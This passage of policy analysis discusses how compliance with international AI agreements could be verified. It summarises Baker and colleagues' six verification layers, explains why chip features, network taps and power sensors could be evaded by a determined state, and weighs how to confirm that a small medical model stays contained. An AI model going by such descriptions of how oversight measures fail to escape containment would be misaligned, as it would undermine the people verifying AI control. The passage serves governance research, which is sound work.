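Baker and colleagues group the options into six "layers", each of which might eventually verify an agreement without the others. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and could provide some assurance with little preparation. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three of these until research has advanced considerably.

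Their assessment is also mainly about activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, while the medical model runs on two chips. Baker and colleagues think that at such a small scale, only the chip features and network taps might be able to confirm that a model stays contained. Sensors could miss a small deployment within their margin of error, and too few people would need to know about it for interviews to be reliable. The chip features and network taps need years of work, and the measures that are ready now are the weakest against a small hidden copy.

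That work had barely begun when they wrote in early 2025. Most of the research problems on their list were receiving little or no attention, and the main funding they identified was $4.1 million granted in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025. An estimate of one to five years offers little reassurance if the work has not started. Progress in AI may shorten the research, but it will also help people find flaws in the finished devices.

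An agency that granted an exemption before the technology was ready could still preserve the evidence by having the holder keep complete training records and seal the randomly chosen pairs of checkpoints, along with the data needed to repeat the training between each pair. A trusted cluster built in 2034 could then check a run that ended in 2030. However, as many as 44 extra checkpoints would have to be guarded for four years, and the ones from late in the run would be nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model.
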